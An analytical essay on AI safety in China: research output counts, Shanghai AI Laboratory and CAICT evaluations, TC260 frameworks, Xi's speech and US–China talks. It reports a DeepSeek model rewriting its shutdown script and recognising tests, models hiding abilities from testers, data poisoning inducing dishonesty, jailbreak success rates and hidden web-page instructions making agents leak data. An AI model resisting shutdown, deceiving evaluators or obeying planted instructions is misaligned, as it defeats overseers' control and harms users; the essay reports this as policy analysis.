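Chinese researchers publish a good deal of work on the safety of advanced AI, and safety testing in China, once rare, is now more common. People outside China sometimes say that hardly anyone there works on the subject. That is closer to the truth if it means people who do the work full-time, especially in companies and independent organisations.

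Much of the evidence comes from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that surveys and translates Chinese work on AI safety. It also tests models, does consulting and contributes to research papers, so it is part of the field it surveys.

### Counting the papers

For its spring 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI counted papers from April 2023 to May 2024 that had a substantial contribution from Chinese authors and studied either large general-purpose models or AI for scientific research. The count included preprints, which are posted online before peer review. Concordia AI left out papers on military uses and on protecting models and data from theft, because it wanted to measure safety rather than security. It also left out studies of smaller models, and acknowledged that this excluded many papers relevant to safety.

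By these rules, Chinese researchers produced nearly 15 papers a month in the latest six months, up from six a month in the seven months before. Concordia AI named 11 main research groups, most of them at universities. Each group needed at least one senior researcher who had guided three or more of the papers, which Concordia AI judged from the last two or three names in the author list. "Chinese" is a loose label here, because one of the 11 groups, Microsoft Research Asia, belongs to an American company, and some of ByteDance's work came from researchers based in the United States.

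Output has grown a lot since then. Concordia AI published a new edition in July 2026, and EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives its main figures. The monthly count rose from about 36 papers in June 2025 to 57 in April 2026. Concordia AI listed 28 main groups, 20 of them at universities, and found that Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, had co-written roughly one paper in ten.

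Comparing a single month with a six-month average can mislead, since researchers tend to finish papers just before conference deadlines. But an unusually busy April can't explain the growth, because the June 2025 figure was already more than double the 2024 average. The rise from 11 groups to 28 is less informative because, if Concordia AI still requires three papers, more groups will qualify whenever everyone publishes more.

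The totals also cover very different kinds of work. Alignment was the most popular subject in 2024, but the count also included papers on watermarking AI-generated text and detecting deepfakes. Some researchers tested models for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness". Others, at Shanghai AI Laboratory, built a benchmark that checks for both harmful answers and Chinese values such as harmony. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* includes later papers on making protein-design models safe and on estimating the risk that AI agents will copy themselves. To find out how many Chinese scientists study loss of control, someone would have to go through the papers and count only those on that subject.

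The figures also don't show whether China does more or less of this work than other countries. That comparison would require an American count made by the same rules. The total number of Chinese AI papers would also help, because safety research may have grown only as fast as Chinese AI research overall.

As evidence of quality, Concordia AI reported that eight of the 11 groups in 2024 had a leading safety researcher who had won or been a contender for a best-paper award at a major conference, or who was among the most cited in the field. It called these measures incomplete and out of date. They also count earlier work that may have had nothing to do with safety.

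### Testing models for dangerous abilities

In 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory assessed about 20 Chinese and Western models for seven kinds of danger:

- hacking
- help with biological and chemical weapons
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research that escapes human supervision
- deception and scheming
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

For each danger, the laboratory set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line to mark a risk it considers intolerable. Developers can release a model in the green zone, below both lines, with continued monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a more controlled release, and developers should stop developing and deploying a model that is past a red line.

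No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, but none did for hacking or unsupervised AI research. The researchers could not rule out that most models were also in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. In a 2026 follow-up, they found that making 1–5% of a model's data inaccurate was enough to make it dishonest about unrelated subjects.

The laboratory set the red lines itself, so a finding that no red line was crossed depends on its judgement as well as on the models. Such findings also go out of date quickly. In late 2025 the laboratory and two partners published PACEbench, a hacking test with networks of several computers, uncertain targets and real defences. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that seven frontier models completed some of the simple tasks but did much worse on the larger networks, and that none got past a real firewall.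 The researchers concluded that AI models did not yet pose a significant hacking threat in the real world. By July 2026, Kimi K3 could complete about half the steps of a simulated attack on a company network in the British and American government tests.

Repeating the same tests on new models would catch such changes, and Concordia AI set up its Frontier AI Risk Monitor in 2025 to do this. The monitor covers 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and four areas: hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Each model gets a capability score and a safety score, and a very capable model with poor safeguards has a high risk index.

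According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, a summary of the first report, the highest risk index rose over the previous year by 31% in hacking, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. Some of the results behind these figures were:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge useful for cyberattacks | Best score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year |
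| CyBench | Hacking-contest puzzles | Best score rose from 25 to 40 in a year |
| SOSBench-Bio | Refusing harmful biology questions | 15% of models refused more than 80% of them, and 35% refused fewer than 20% |
| StrongReject | Resisting 31 jailbreaks (tricks for getting round safeguards) | 40% of models scored above 80, and 20% scored below 60 |
| MASK | Honesty | Four models scored above 80, and 30% scored below 50 |

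The results did not divide neatly by country. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest and steadiest risk, and only they consistently scored above 80 on resisting jailbreaks. The risk index for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax rose and then fell in every area except loss of control. Grok, which is also American, was singled out for a sharp rise in loss-of-control risk.

The monitor's report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia AI launched a second version of the platform in Shanghai on 19 July. In August its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of that rise may come from changes to the tests or scoring in the new version, so it may not be directly comparable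 with the increases of 17–50% in the first report.

DeepSeek later paid for a more detailed test. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compared the model with its predecessor, the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In all five areas tested, V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models. It could help people find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target on its own. Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's responses lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100.

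In the most alarming result, the model rewrote its shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases when it ran without guardrails (extra protections around the model) and in 12% when it ran with them. But Concordia AI found that the model often recognised this benchmark as a test, so the figures may not reflect how it would behave in ordinary use.

### What a state institute tests

CAICT, a state-affiliated research institute, started its own safety benchmark in April 2024. Its most detailed published results, from July 2025, cover 15 open-weight coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. CAICT rated two of them high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". When people without expertise described what they wanted in words, the models produced working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of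 advanced prompt attacks and resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose.

Nine of the 15 models were Alibaba's, so the averages mostly describe one company. ChinAI (2026) notes that CAICT anonymised most of its results, which makes them much less useful for choosing between models or judging a particular developer.

CAICT also tests for hallucination, or how often models present false statements as fact. All 15 models in one test had a rate above 10%, according to ChinAI. CAICT and the technology company Ant Group also found sensitive categories in 6% of the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 writes out, and called this a new type of risk to content security. Content security means keeping AI output within what Chinese law and the Communist Party allow.

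CAICT has compared Chinese and foreign benchmarks and found that the methods overlap, but that foreign testers concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese testers concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. A newer official project seems to fit this description. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, July 2026) reported that the authorities were building a benchmark to address concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations.

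Chinese AI safety tests cover more than politics, as CAICT's work on attack code and Shanghai AI Laboratory's assessments show. But an American who hears that a Chinese state institute runs regular safety tests may picture tests for bioweapons and rogue AI, which would mostly be projection.

### Where knowing Chinese helps

Analysts can assess much of the technical work without reading Chinese. Chinese scientists publish many papers in English, including Shanghai AI Laboratory's assessments, and Concordia AI publishes its newsletter and DeepSeek report in English. American researchers developed several of the benchmarks in the Risk Monitor, including WMDP and MASK, and foreign testers can rerun them on any open-weight model.

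Reading Chinese is more useful for finding out which tests exist. Jeffrey Ding of ChinAI follows CAICT's work closely in Chinese, but in 2025 he concluded that its safety benchmark had shrunk and now dealt largely with hallucinations. He later found the coding tests in a CAICT report and corrected himself. Since even he missed them, a reader who finds nothing in English has very weak grounds for saying that nobody in China has run a test.

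The same report led Ding to research at Peking University showing that a short prompt about the distance between two paths in a tree, a standard idea in computer science, could make DeepSeek's R1 reason endlessly. Random garbled characters could do the same. Anyone who had downloaded R1 could have checked this in minutes, but only after hearing of it, and the coverage Ding cites was on a Chinese cybersecurity platform.

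CAICT announced its 2026 tests in Chinese as well. It invited companies to register, planned to test their models in June and July, and promised to issue certificates and publish the results. Companies that expect to do badly may not register. One item on the list, which Ding translates as "AI coding autonomy rate", may be another case of the ambiguous word 自主. An English reader would take it to mean how much programming AI can do alone, but it could mean how much of the code is home-grown, which would fit its listing under infrastructure.

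Chinese sources can also show who has official standing. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026) lists the leaders of a new working group, apparently part of the standards committee TC260. The chair is Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, and his deputies include Wei Kai of CAICT and an official from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. At the first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". Someone who knew the laboratory only from its English papers might think it was an academic group with no way to influence policy. But Zhou's position doesn't show that the committee will adopt his laboratory's red lines, and the police and cybersecurity officials who lead the group with him may have other priorities.

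Even Chinese sources do not make clear how much funding AI safety receives. A Chinese study of charitable giving put donations to scientific research at 14.6 billion yuan in 2023 but had no separate figure for AI safety.

### How small the field may be

The sceptics' best evidence is about staffing. In *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, CMLKevin and Sun (2026) estimate that the main Chinese AI companies each have only five to ten people working on alignment and reducing harm. Employees told them that project leaders want senior researchers to improve capabilities instead, and that companies consider slower development too costly. CMLKevin and Sun were looking for donors and partners for a team that would work inside these companies, so a staff shortage helps their case. They also teach courses to company employees, which gives them better access than most outsiders have.

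Their estimate is consistent with the size of ByteDance's recruitment drive in October 2026. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reports that the company sought 10 researchers for a new AI safety team, which Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) calls the first such department at a Chinese frontier laboratory. Sceptics can also point to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which reports that nine leading Chinese companies published safety results for only 3.6% of their models, although the companies may have tested others privately.

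Independent organisations are even scarcer. Nick Corvino wrote in ChinaTalk that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money" and few full-time jobs to apply for. Foreign charities can't simply pay them, because, according to EconoTimes, they must either register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, whose bank account has to receive the funds for any temporary project.

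The shortage of independent groups is a weakness, because they can criticise companies and governments more freely than state-backed laboratories can. It also makes the field look smaller than it is to Americans who expect safety research to happen in nonprofits and dedicated company teams. Most Chinese safety research happens in university departments, where a professor may supervise several AI safety papers a year alongside other work.

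Sceptics also complain that the same few senior people keep appearing. Zhou runs the laboratory that contributed to a tenth of the papers, chairs the working group, and was among the prominent figures at Concordia AI's safety forum in July 2026. A list of 28 groups suggests that research no longer depends on a handful of professors. Public argument about the gravest risks may still depend on a few people, and the number of papers is weak evidence about that or about whether the scientists who speak up are sincere.

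Interpretability had the fewest entries in Concordia AI's 2024 count. Concordia AI described interpretability work on frontier models as relatively lacking, but the low number was partly due to its decision to exclude research on small models, which researchers often use to study interpretability. The exceptions included a Peking University group that could read a model's representation of other people's beliefs from the model's internal activity. A fair comparison with the West would have to include research on small models from both sides.

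Official support may also not last. China's counterpart to the British and American testing institutes is a network called CnAISDA. Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that the government backed it mainly to gain a place in international discussions, and that economic growth was a more immediate concern for Chinese leaders. Officials with those motives can still fund good research, but they might lose interest if the international discussions stopped.

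Concordia AI is also involved in the field it reports on. It and Shanghai AI Laboratory jointly wrote the risk framework behind the laboratory's assessments. Two of its staff contributed to a Peking University paper on AI deception, the kind of paper it counts. It hosted a safety forum at the Shanghai conference that its *Special Edition* (2025) describes, and in October 2026 it briefed staff at OpenAI's headquarters, according to Maxwell's *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (2026). Because Concordia AI promotes cooperation on safety, it benefits if foreigners believe that China has a serious safety community. It also tests models for a fee, so it may want to keep its customers.

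In its defence, Concordia AI publishes findings that don't help its case. It removed five groups from its 2024 list because they had published too little, and it reported that Chinese industry associations were mainly concerned with content and data security. It says that DeepSeek agreed the fee in advance and could not change or veto the results, which included the shutdown figures. Outsiders can also check part of its work, because it released the full list of papers behind its 2024 count. A sceptic could read a random 50 of them and judge how many are about the safety of advanced AI.

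## Reading Chinese AI safety policy

*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, Carnegie Endowment, October 2025) described growing concern among Chinese policy advisers about catastrophic risks, such as terrorists using AI to make weapons or AI systems escaping human control. Shortly before, Alex Colville of the China Media Project had argued that what Chinese officials call AI safety puts the Party's political security first. Both accounts rest on real documents, and to weigh them a reader needs to know who issued each document, whether companies have to obey it, and what an English summary is likely to leave out.

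### Three versions of one framework

TC260, the standards committee, has published a framework on AI risks every September since 2024, most recently the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). It prepared this version with research institutes and companies under the guidance of the CAC, China's lead internet regulator, according to a notice on the state news agency's website (新华网, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) says "the Chinese government issued" the framework, which could lead English readers to mistake it for law.

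The framework is voluntary guidance, but companies still have a reason to follow it. In a state television interview, republished by 杭州网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng called it a yardstick (标尺) that regulators can use when they supervise a company.

Loss of control and misuse appear in all three versions, and TC260 has described them more concretely each time:

| Version | Loss of control | Misuse |
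|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | AI might one day seek power and try to take control from people | AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons |
| 2.0 (2025) | People should keep the final decision, with "circuit breakers" for extreme situations | Terrorists could get weapons knowledge from AI, and criminals could build malicious models from open-weight ones |
| 3.0 (2026) | Some models have reportedly disabled shutdown scripts, hidden their abilities from testers and broken into outside systems | Attackers can launch complex cyberattacks by giving instructions in ordinary language |

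Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* already found "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks" in the 2024 version. Sheehan and Singer thought the 2025 passage on weapons was perhaps the most detailed official Chinese acknowledgement that AI models absorb dangerous knowledge during training. The remedies were less substantial, and TC260 proposed little more against the misuse of open-weight models than better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others built on it.

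TC260 attributes the cases in the 2026 version to industry reports and names no company or model. The cases are therefore evidence of what Chinese officials have been reading rather than of what Chinese testers have found. In the preface, TC260 also warns that AI is beginning to improve itself recursively (自我递归提升) and that its development may outrun people's ability to predict and control it.

In the 2025 version, TC260 classed escape from human control as a derivative (衍生) risk, one of AI's wider effects on society. In 2026 it kept that entry but also listed deceiving testers, hiding abilities and refusing instructions as inherent (内生) risks, alongside hallucination. Developers can test for inherent faults and try to fix them, so TC260 seems to have begun treating loss of control partly as an engineering problem. A reader who searched only for 失控 ("loss of control") would miss the new entry,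 because its heading is 行为偏离预期 ("behaviour that departs from expectations").

Where 失控 does appear, it may refer to problems like an agent leaking a company's files, rather than the AI takeover an English reader might imagine. One of the 2026 principles calls for preventing agents' behaviour from going out of control (智能体行为失控). Chinese officials had spent the spring dealing with OpenClaw, a popular program that lets AI agents act on a user's computer. Concordia AI reported that the national cybersecurity response team warned of malicious plugins, agents misunderstanding what users wanted, and web pages with hidden instructions that made OpenClaw leak data. The Ministry of State Security's guide to using OpenClaw safely drew more than a million views on one social network.

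TC260 publishes its own English translation in the same file as the Chinese, but the translation uses "secondary" for 衍生 in the chapter on risks and "derivative" in the chapter on remedies. An English reader could mistake these for two separate categories.

Other entries look out of place under "safety", and a short summary would probably omit them. TC260 lists "certain countries" that use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software among the inherent risks. It doesn't name the countries, but the description fits American policy. TC260 also describes attacks on a model's safeguards as a way to make it produce illegal information (违法信息), a category that in China includes a good deal of political speech.

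Sheehan and Singer considered whether TC260's discussion of catastrophe in the 2025 version of its framework was aimed at foreign readers, and concluded that the audience was mainly domestic. TC260 had supplied an English translation and linked the project to a Chinese diplomatic initiative. But officials released the framework during China's annual cybersecurity week, a domestic event, rather than at the United Nations the following week, and the 2024 version had already led to Chinese standards. The third version came out less than two weeks before Xi met Trump in Washington, but the date is weak evidence that anyone timed it for the summit, because the release was at the same annual event.

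Whether the warnings become requirements depends on the standards that follow. TC260 took only four months to turn the first framework into a draft list of standards. But in the spring, Concordia AI listed TC260's priorities for 2026 as grading risks, agent safety, guardrails, data protection, companies' ability to manage AI security, and services that imitate people. None is specifically about loss of control, though work on agents and guardrails may cover part of it.

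Testing is also behind. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), an official from one of the CAC's technical centres admitted that China still needed regular expert testing to detect poisoned training data, find backdoors in open-source components, and check how well guardrails work.

### The standard a chatbot has to pass

China's basic safety requirements for generative AI services took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard's number begins with GB/T, which marks a recommended national standard. A plain GB marks a compulsory one, such as the standard for labelling AI-generated content. From the prefix alone, a reader would conclude that companies can ignore the safety requirements.

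A company must "file" (备案) a model with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before it can legally launch the model in China, and the China Media Project explains that the model must meet the CAC's standards for the filing to succeed. In practice, filing works more like an approval than the submission of paperwork the English word suggests, and it gives a recommended standard much of the force of a compulsory one.

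The standard requires each company to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and to update it at least once a month. The questions must cover all 31 of the standard's risks, as well as every type of content and every language the service supports.

In a set of sample questions illustrating the political risks, advocating human rights can threaten state power, Taiwan's democratisation counts as "undermining national unity", and academic research or public art can be a form of "terrorism and extremism". The samples are not part of the standard, but one of the main bodies that drafted it helped write them, and their publishers marketed them as a supplement, so they are good evidence of how the drafters understood the standard.

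Colville then asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai) recommended nothing and described the government's efforts to protect the cultures of all ethnic groups. Alibaba's model suggested some programmes but also promoted government-sponsored ones. When asked about Taiwan, Zhipu's model answered that "there is no such thing as a 'democratization process'" there.

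These answers fit the political part of the standard. They don't show how much effort the same companies put into other risks, because Colville didn't test for those. He also notes that two scientists who contributed to the standards had written a paper on international AI safety with Sheehan and Singer. He takes this as a sign that the standards reflect how China mainly understands the subject. It could as easily mean that some Chinese specialists work on both political content and catastrophic risk and see no conflict between them.

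### What a state institute thinks is urgent

CAICT, a state-affiliated institute that also tests models, published a report on AI safety in November 2025. According to Concordia AI's summary, CAICT considers the gravest risk, loss of control over AGI, to be possible but a medium-to-low priority because it is unlikely in the near term. A headline writer could turn this into "Chinese state institute accepts AGI risk" or "Chinese state institute plays down AGI risk", but each headline would give only half of the position.

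The report is non-binding but not purely academic. Jeffrey Ding, who translated the first half for ChinAI, notes that its four authors came from CAICT, the industry ministry, the Ministry of Public Security and an industry alliance. They cited Stanford's AI Index and German research on jailbreaks, so they had heard the foreign arguments and still ranked the risk low. They also listed "value alignment lapses" (价值对齐失效) among the unknown risks that rapid progress might bring.

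Their timing matched what some senior Chinese scientists expected. In a lecture a month later, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University predicted that truly autonomous AGI would take 15 to 20 years. Zhang also warned that deception by models was becoming more prominent. An American who expects AGI in two or three years could read "medium-to-low" as complacency, even though much of the disagreement is about when AGI will arrive.

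CAICT's priorities may already have changed. In February 2026 it added a category called frontier safety to its benchmark, covering self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Concordia AI cautions that the tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these topics.

CAICT also belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which Chinese institutions launched in February 2025 around the Paris AI summit. Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory are members too. CnAISDA is a network of existing organisations and cannot make a company submit a model for testing, though foreigners often call it China's AI safety institute, after the British and American bodies. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, is more accurate. It means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which puts development first and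 does not suggest a regulator. The Carnegie Endowment's view that Beijing backed it mainly to gain a seat in international discussions is consistent with that design.

### Xi's speech

Xi Jinping gave the keynote address at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. A leader's speech shows officials what to work on, although it is not law. This one was public, whereas Xi had made his fullest previous remarks on AI in closed Politburo sessions, and outsiders had seen only summaries of them.

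Rebecca Arcesati wrote in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that Xi's remarks at the conference were his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. In January he had applied the idea to future technologies in general. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, noted that Xi also gave the risks and a call for early warnings a prominent place, whereas leaders used to leave safety until the end or mention it in passing.

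An English summary that quotes only the warning would misrepresent the speech. Xi struck Arcesati mainly as a leader who wants people and intelligent machines to work together, on the condition that humans stay in control. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, another consultancy, noted that Xi also repeated China's commitment to open AI models. She expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish.

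Lu links the change to the progress of Chinese models. When they were well behind, officials thought regulating applications was enough. As the models approach the frontier, the danger to China becomes more immediate, and a country that wants to lead on AI has to discuss what worries everyone else. She leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic, and whether action will follow. What regulators later require will be better evidence of that than the speech.

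Arcesati suspects that Xi had flaws in the models themselves in mind when he spoke of "inherent and secondary" risks in July. A document from September lends this modest support by listing deceptive behaviour under inherent risks, though it can't prove what Xi meant in July.

### Regulators, draft laws and export rules

In early September, a few days before the new framework came out, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology. By then, similar language had appeared at several levels. Planners had asked for monitoring, early warnings and emergency response in the Five-Year Plan. Legal scholars used almost the same list that spring, Xi called for similar measures in July, and TC260 repeated them in September. Some of these officials and scholars were probably following wording that the leadership had already approved,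 so the four statements are probably not four independent endorsements.

The scholars' proposals go further than the plan. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences outlined changes to its model AI law that would make developers guard against catastrophic crises caused by loss of control or by failures that spread from system to system. A group at the China University of Political Science and Law, where Wen teaches, wrote that risks were becoming "systemic and extreme" as AI improved. The two groups increasingly share members, so their agreement is less independent than it looks. More expert drafts followed in October. All of these texts are by scholars, and the government had still not said when, or whether, it would pass a general AI law. The revised Cybersecurity Law has legal force, but only one of its clauses covers AI.

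China can enforce its export rules, but whether they concern safety is less clear. Its October 2026 proposal would control 23 AI technologies. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026) reports that talks had begun by June under the Commerce Ministry, with options ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) mentions two other ideas under discussion: criminalising the theft or leaking of Chinese model technology and limiting who may fund AI start-ups.

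Those ideas would protect Chinese technology from foreigners but do little to protect anyone from a dangerous model. Other evidence suggests concern about the risks of the models themselves. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes a possible system of "tiered governance" (分级管理) to balance the benefits of open-weight models against their security risks. The new TC260 framework forbids certain ways of downloading and using open models, according to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a fuller text of the television interview. Arcesati thought in July that outsiders couldn't yet tell which worry was driving the export talks. The October proposal doesn't settle the question, because a licence can serve both purposes.

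Headlines about a Chinese clampdown would also have misled readers about its scale. Concordia AI wrote in its brief on the October controls that they were "not the end of open weight".

### How both readings can hold

Most of the evidence for political control comes from documents that companies must comply with, while most of the evidence for concern about catastrophe comes from documents that don't bind them. The generative AI standard and the CAC's filing system support Colville, who was describing what Chinese regulators enforce. The frameworks, CAICT's new benchmark, the scholars' drafts and Xi's speech support Sheehan and Singer, who were describing what the regulators' advisers have begun to worry about.

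Sheehan and Singer disagree with Colville less than their conclusions suggest. They accept that control of politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules and will probably remain so. Colville accepts that some of the 31 risks match international standards. He wrote before the second and third frameworks and Xi's speech. Those later documents make it hard to argue that Chinese talk of AI safety is only about censorship, but they don't weaken his account of what a company must do to launch a chatbot.

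The frameworks' voluntary status is not a good reason to dismiss them. According to Geopolitechs, the CAC has been in no hurry to issue binding laws since its rules on generative AI, and keeps its influence through TC260's annual updates. If the CAC now prefers to work this way, a new concern would appear in guidance first whether or not officials took it seriously.

The Party's concerns about censorship and rogue AI may both come from its desire for control. Sheehan and Singer list among the Party's fears that AI could escape human "and therefore the party's" control. A leadership that wants to control what chatbots tell people about Taiwan has its own reasons to dislike a model that ignores instructions. An American who sees only the shared fear of rogue AI is mirror imaging, but focusing only on the censorship assumes too much difference.

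New evidence could still favour one reading. If the CAC refused to register a model because it could help someone make a biological weapon, or if TC260 wrote a standard requiring tests for deception and shutdown, catastrophic risk would have become part of the rules companies must follow. If several more frameworks appear without any such standard, concern about catastrophic risk will look more like commentary.

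### The US–China dialogue

Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. It was a second attempt. The two governments met in Geneva in May 2024 and indicated that autumn that another round was likely, but the talks lapsed.

Opinion was divided before and after the Beijing visit. The Carnegie Endowment supported putting AI on the agenda because people can misuse a powerful model no matter where it was built. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire argued that Beijing would not negotiate on AI safety in good faith, and recommended narrow talks combined with maximum pressure through export controls. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang said the summit produced almost nothing on science and technology. Fudan University (2026) called the long-term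 prospects for cooperation "promising".

The first session took place in New York in September, during trade talks. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to warn each other about AI incidents, and that chip controls stayed off the agenda. Days later, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for such incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

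Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) quotes a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman, who placed the dialogue within the two countries' economic and trade consultations. The same ministry led the discussions on restricting exports of Chinese models. The CAC and TC260 have thought most about the risks, but they may have a smaller part in the talks than an American would expect from the word "safety".

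By late November the leaders had met again, in Shenzhen, and their governments had given different accounts of what they agreed. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's announcement that both sides wanted humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. The Chinese state news agency's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (ed. Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, but it doesn't mention military decisions. The American version is more specific, so it's worth looking for a Chinese text that confirms it before relying on it.

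The two governments use different names for the subject of the talks. The White House said in September that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". But three days after the summit ended, a Chinese spokesperson was still talking about a dialogue on AI, in Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In the Shenzhen account, Xi uses "artificial intelligence" and Trump uses "super intelligence". The latter is only the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general, though a reader could easily take it to mean that the two countries are negotiating about machines far beyond human ability.

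Each government has some reason to suspect that the other uses safety as a cover. Americans who have read about the political test questions may expect Chinese negotiators to be interested mainly in controlling information. Chinese officials can point to Bessent's statement after Shenzhen that American companies' technological lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and to the new limits on China's access to advanced chips that Washington announced three days before the meeting. When Wen discussed the framework on state television, the interviewer mentioned American technology executives who wanted AI development to slow down and who also described Chinese progress as a threat to American security.

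The suspicion affects what the talks can achieve. McGuire would use chip controls to make Beijing take safety seriously. But TC260 lists foreign export controls as an *anquan* ("safety" or "security") risk, so Chinese negotiators may see the pressure as part of the problem they came to discuss. McGuire could reply that TC260 lists them to gain a bargaining point, and the framework can't disprove that. Still, an American team that had read only about deceptive models and weapons would be surprised when the conversation turned to chips.

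Incident warnings look like the most promising subject, since TC260 has described some of the behaviour that worries American testers, such as models breaking out of test environments. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent also expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But the two sides would have to define a serious incident. If the Chinese text used only the term AI *anquan* incident, the definition could cover a chatbot that spread banned political content, which Washington would not want to hear about or help to prevent.

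Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither Bessent's remarks afterwards nor the Chinese account supplied these details. Trump, who told the Shenzhen gathering that he opposed global AI rules, is due to meet Xi again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

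## Judging what Chinese AI companies do about safety

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a document that describes the dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Concluding that a Chinese company does little about safety because it hasn't published such a document is mirror imaging, because it assumes that any company that cared about safety would show it as an American company does.

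American companies began writing these frameworks when no law required them, partly to win outsiders' trust. A Chinese company has to satisfy a regulator first, by filing its model with the CAC. According to *Red Lines*, Chinese rules also give the authorities access to training data and model parameters. Outsiders can see that a service is on the CAC's register, but not what the company submitted.

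A published framework is still useful because outsiders can compare what a company does with what it promised. A company without one is harder to hold to account, but it may still test its models. Outsiders must look for other evidence in how the company releases models, whom it employs, what its engineers write about training, and how often its models refuse dangerous requests.

### A pledge with no record of compliance

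The nearest Chinese equivalent to these frameworks is the AI *anquan* pledge that 17 companies signed in December 2024. According to the China Media Project, they include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Z.ai, Huawei, the internet security company Qihoo 360 and a subsidiary of ByteDance. The pledge proposed a system for testing models during development, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw the pledge as a sign of "surprising consensus" between Chinese and American developers on safeguards. Alex Colville disagreed because he thought the signatories probably put political security first.

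That argument is about what the companies meant. There seems to be no public company-by-company record of whether they kept their promises. Some later actions fit the pledge. DeepSeek paid for an outside risk assessment in August 2026, and ByteDance set up a safety department in October. But both came at least 20 months after the signing, so the pledge may have had little to do with either. According to CAISI, when Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it reported no results for the model's safeguards or its resistance to attack. Z.ai may have run such tests and kept the results private.

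### Z.ai holds back GLM-5.3

Z.ai handled its next model differently. In mid-August it announced that it would withhold GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai also set up tiered access, with selected security partners using the model in controlled environments. The delay applied only to downloads, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists the model as already available to subscribers and to developers who paid to use it on Z.ai's servers.

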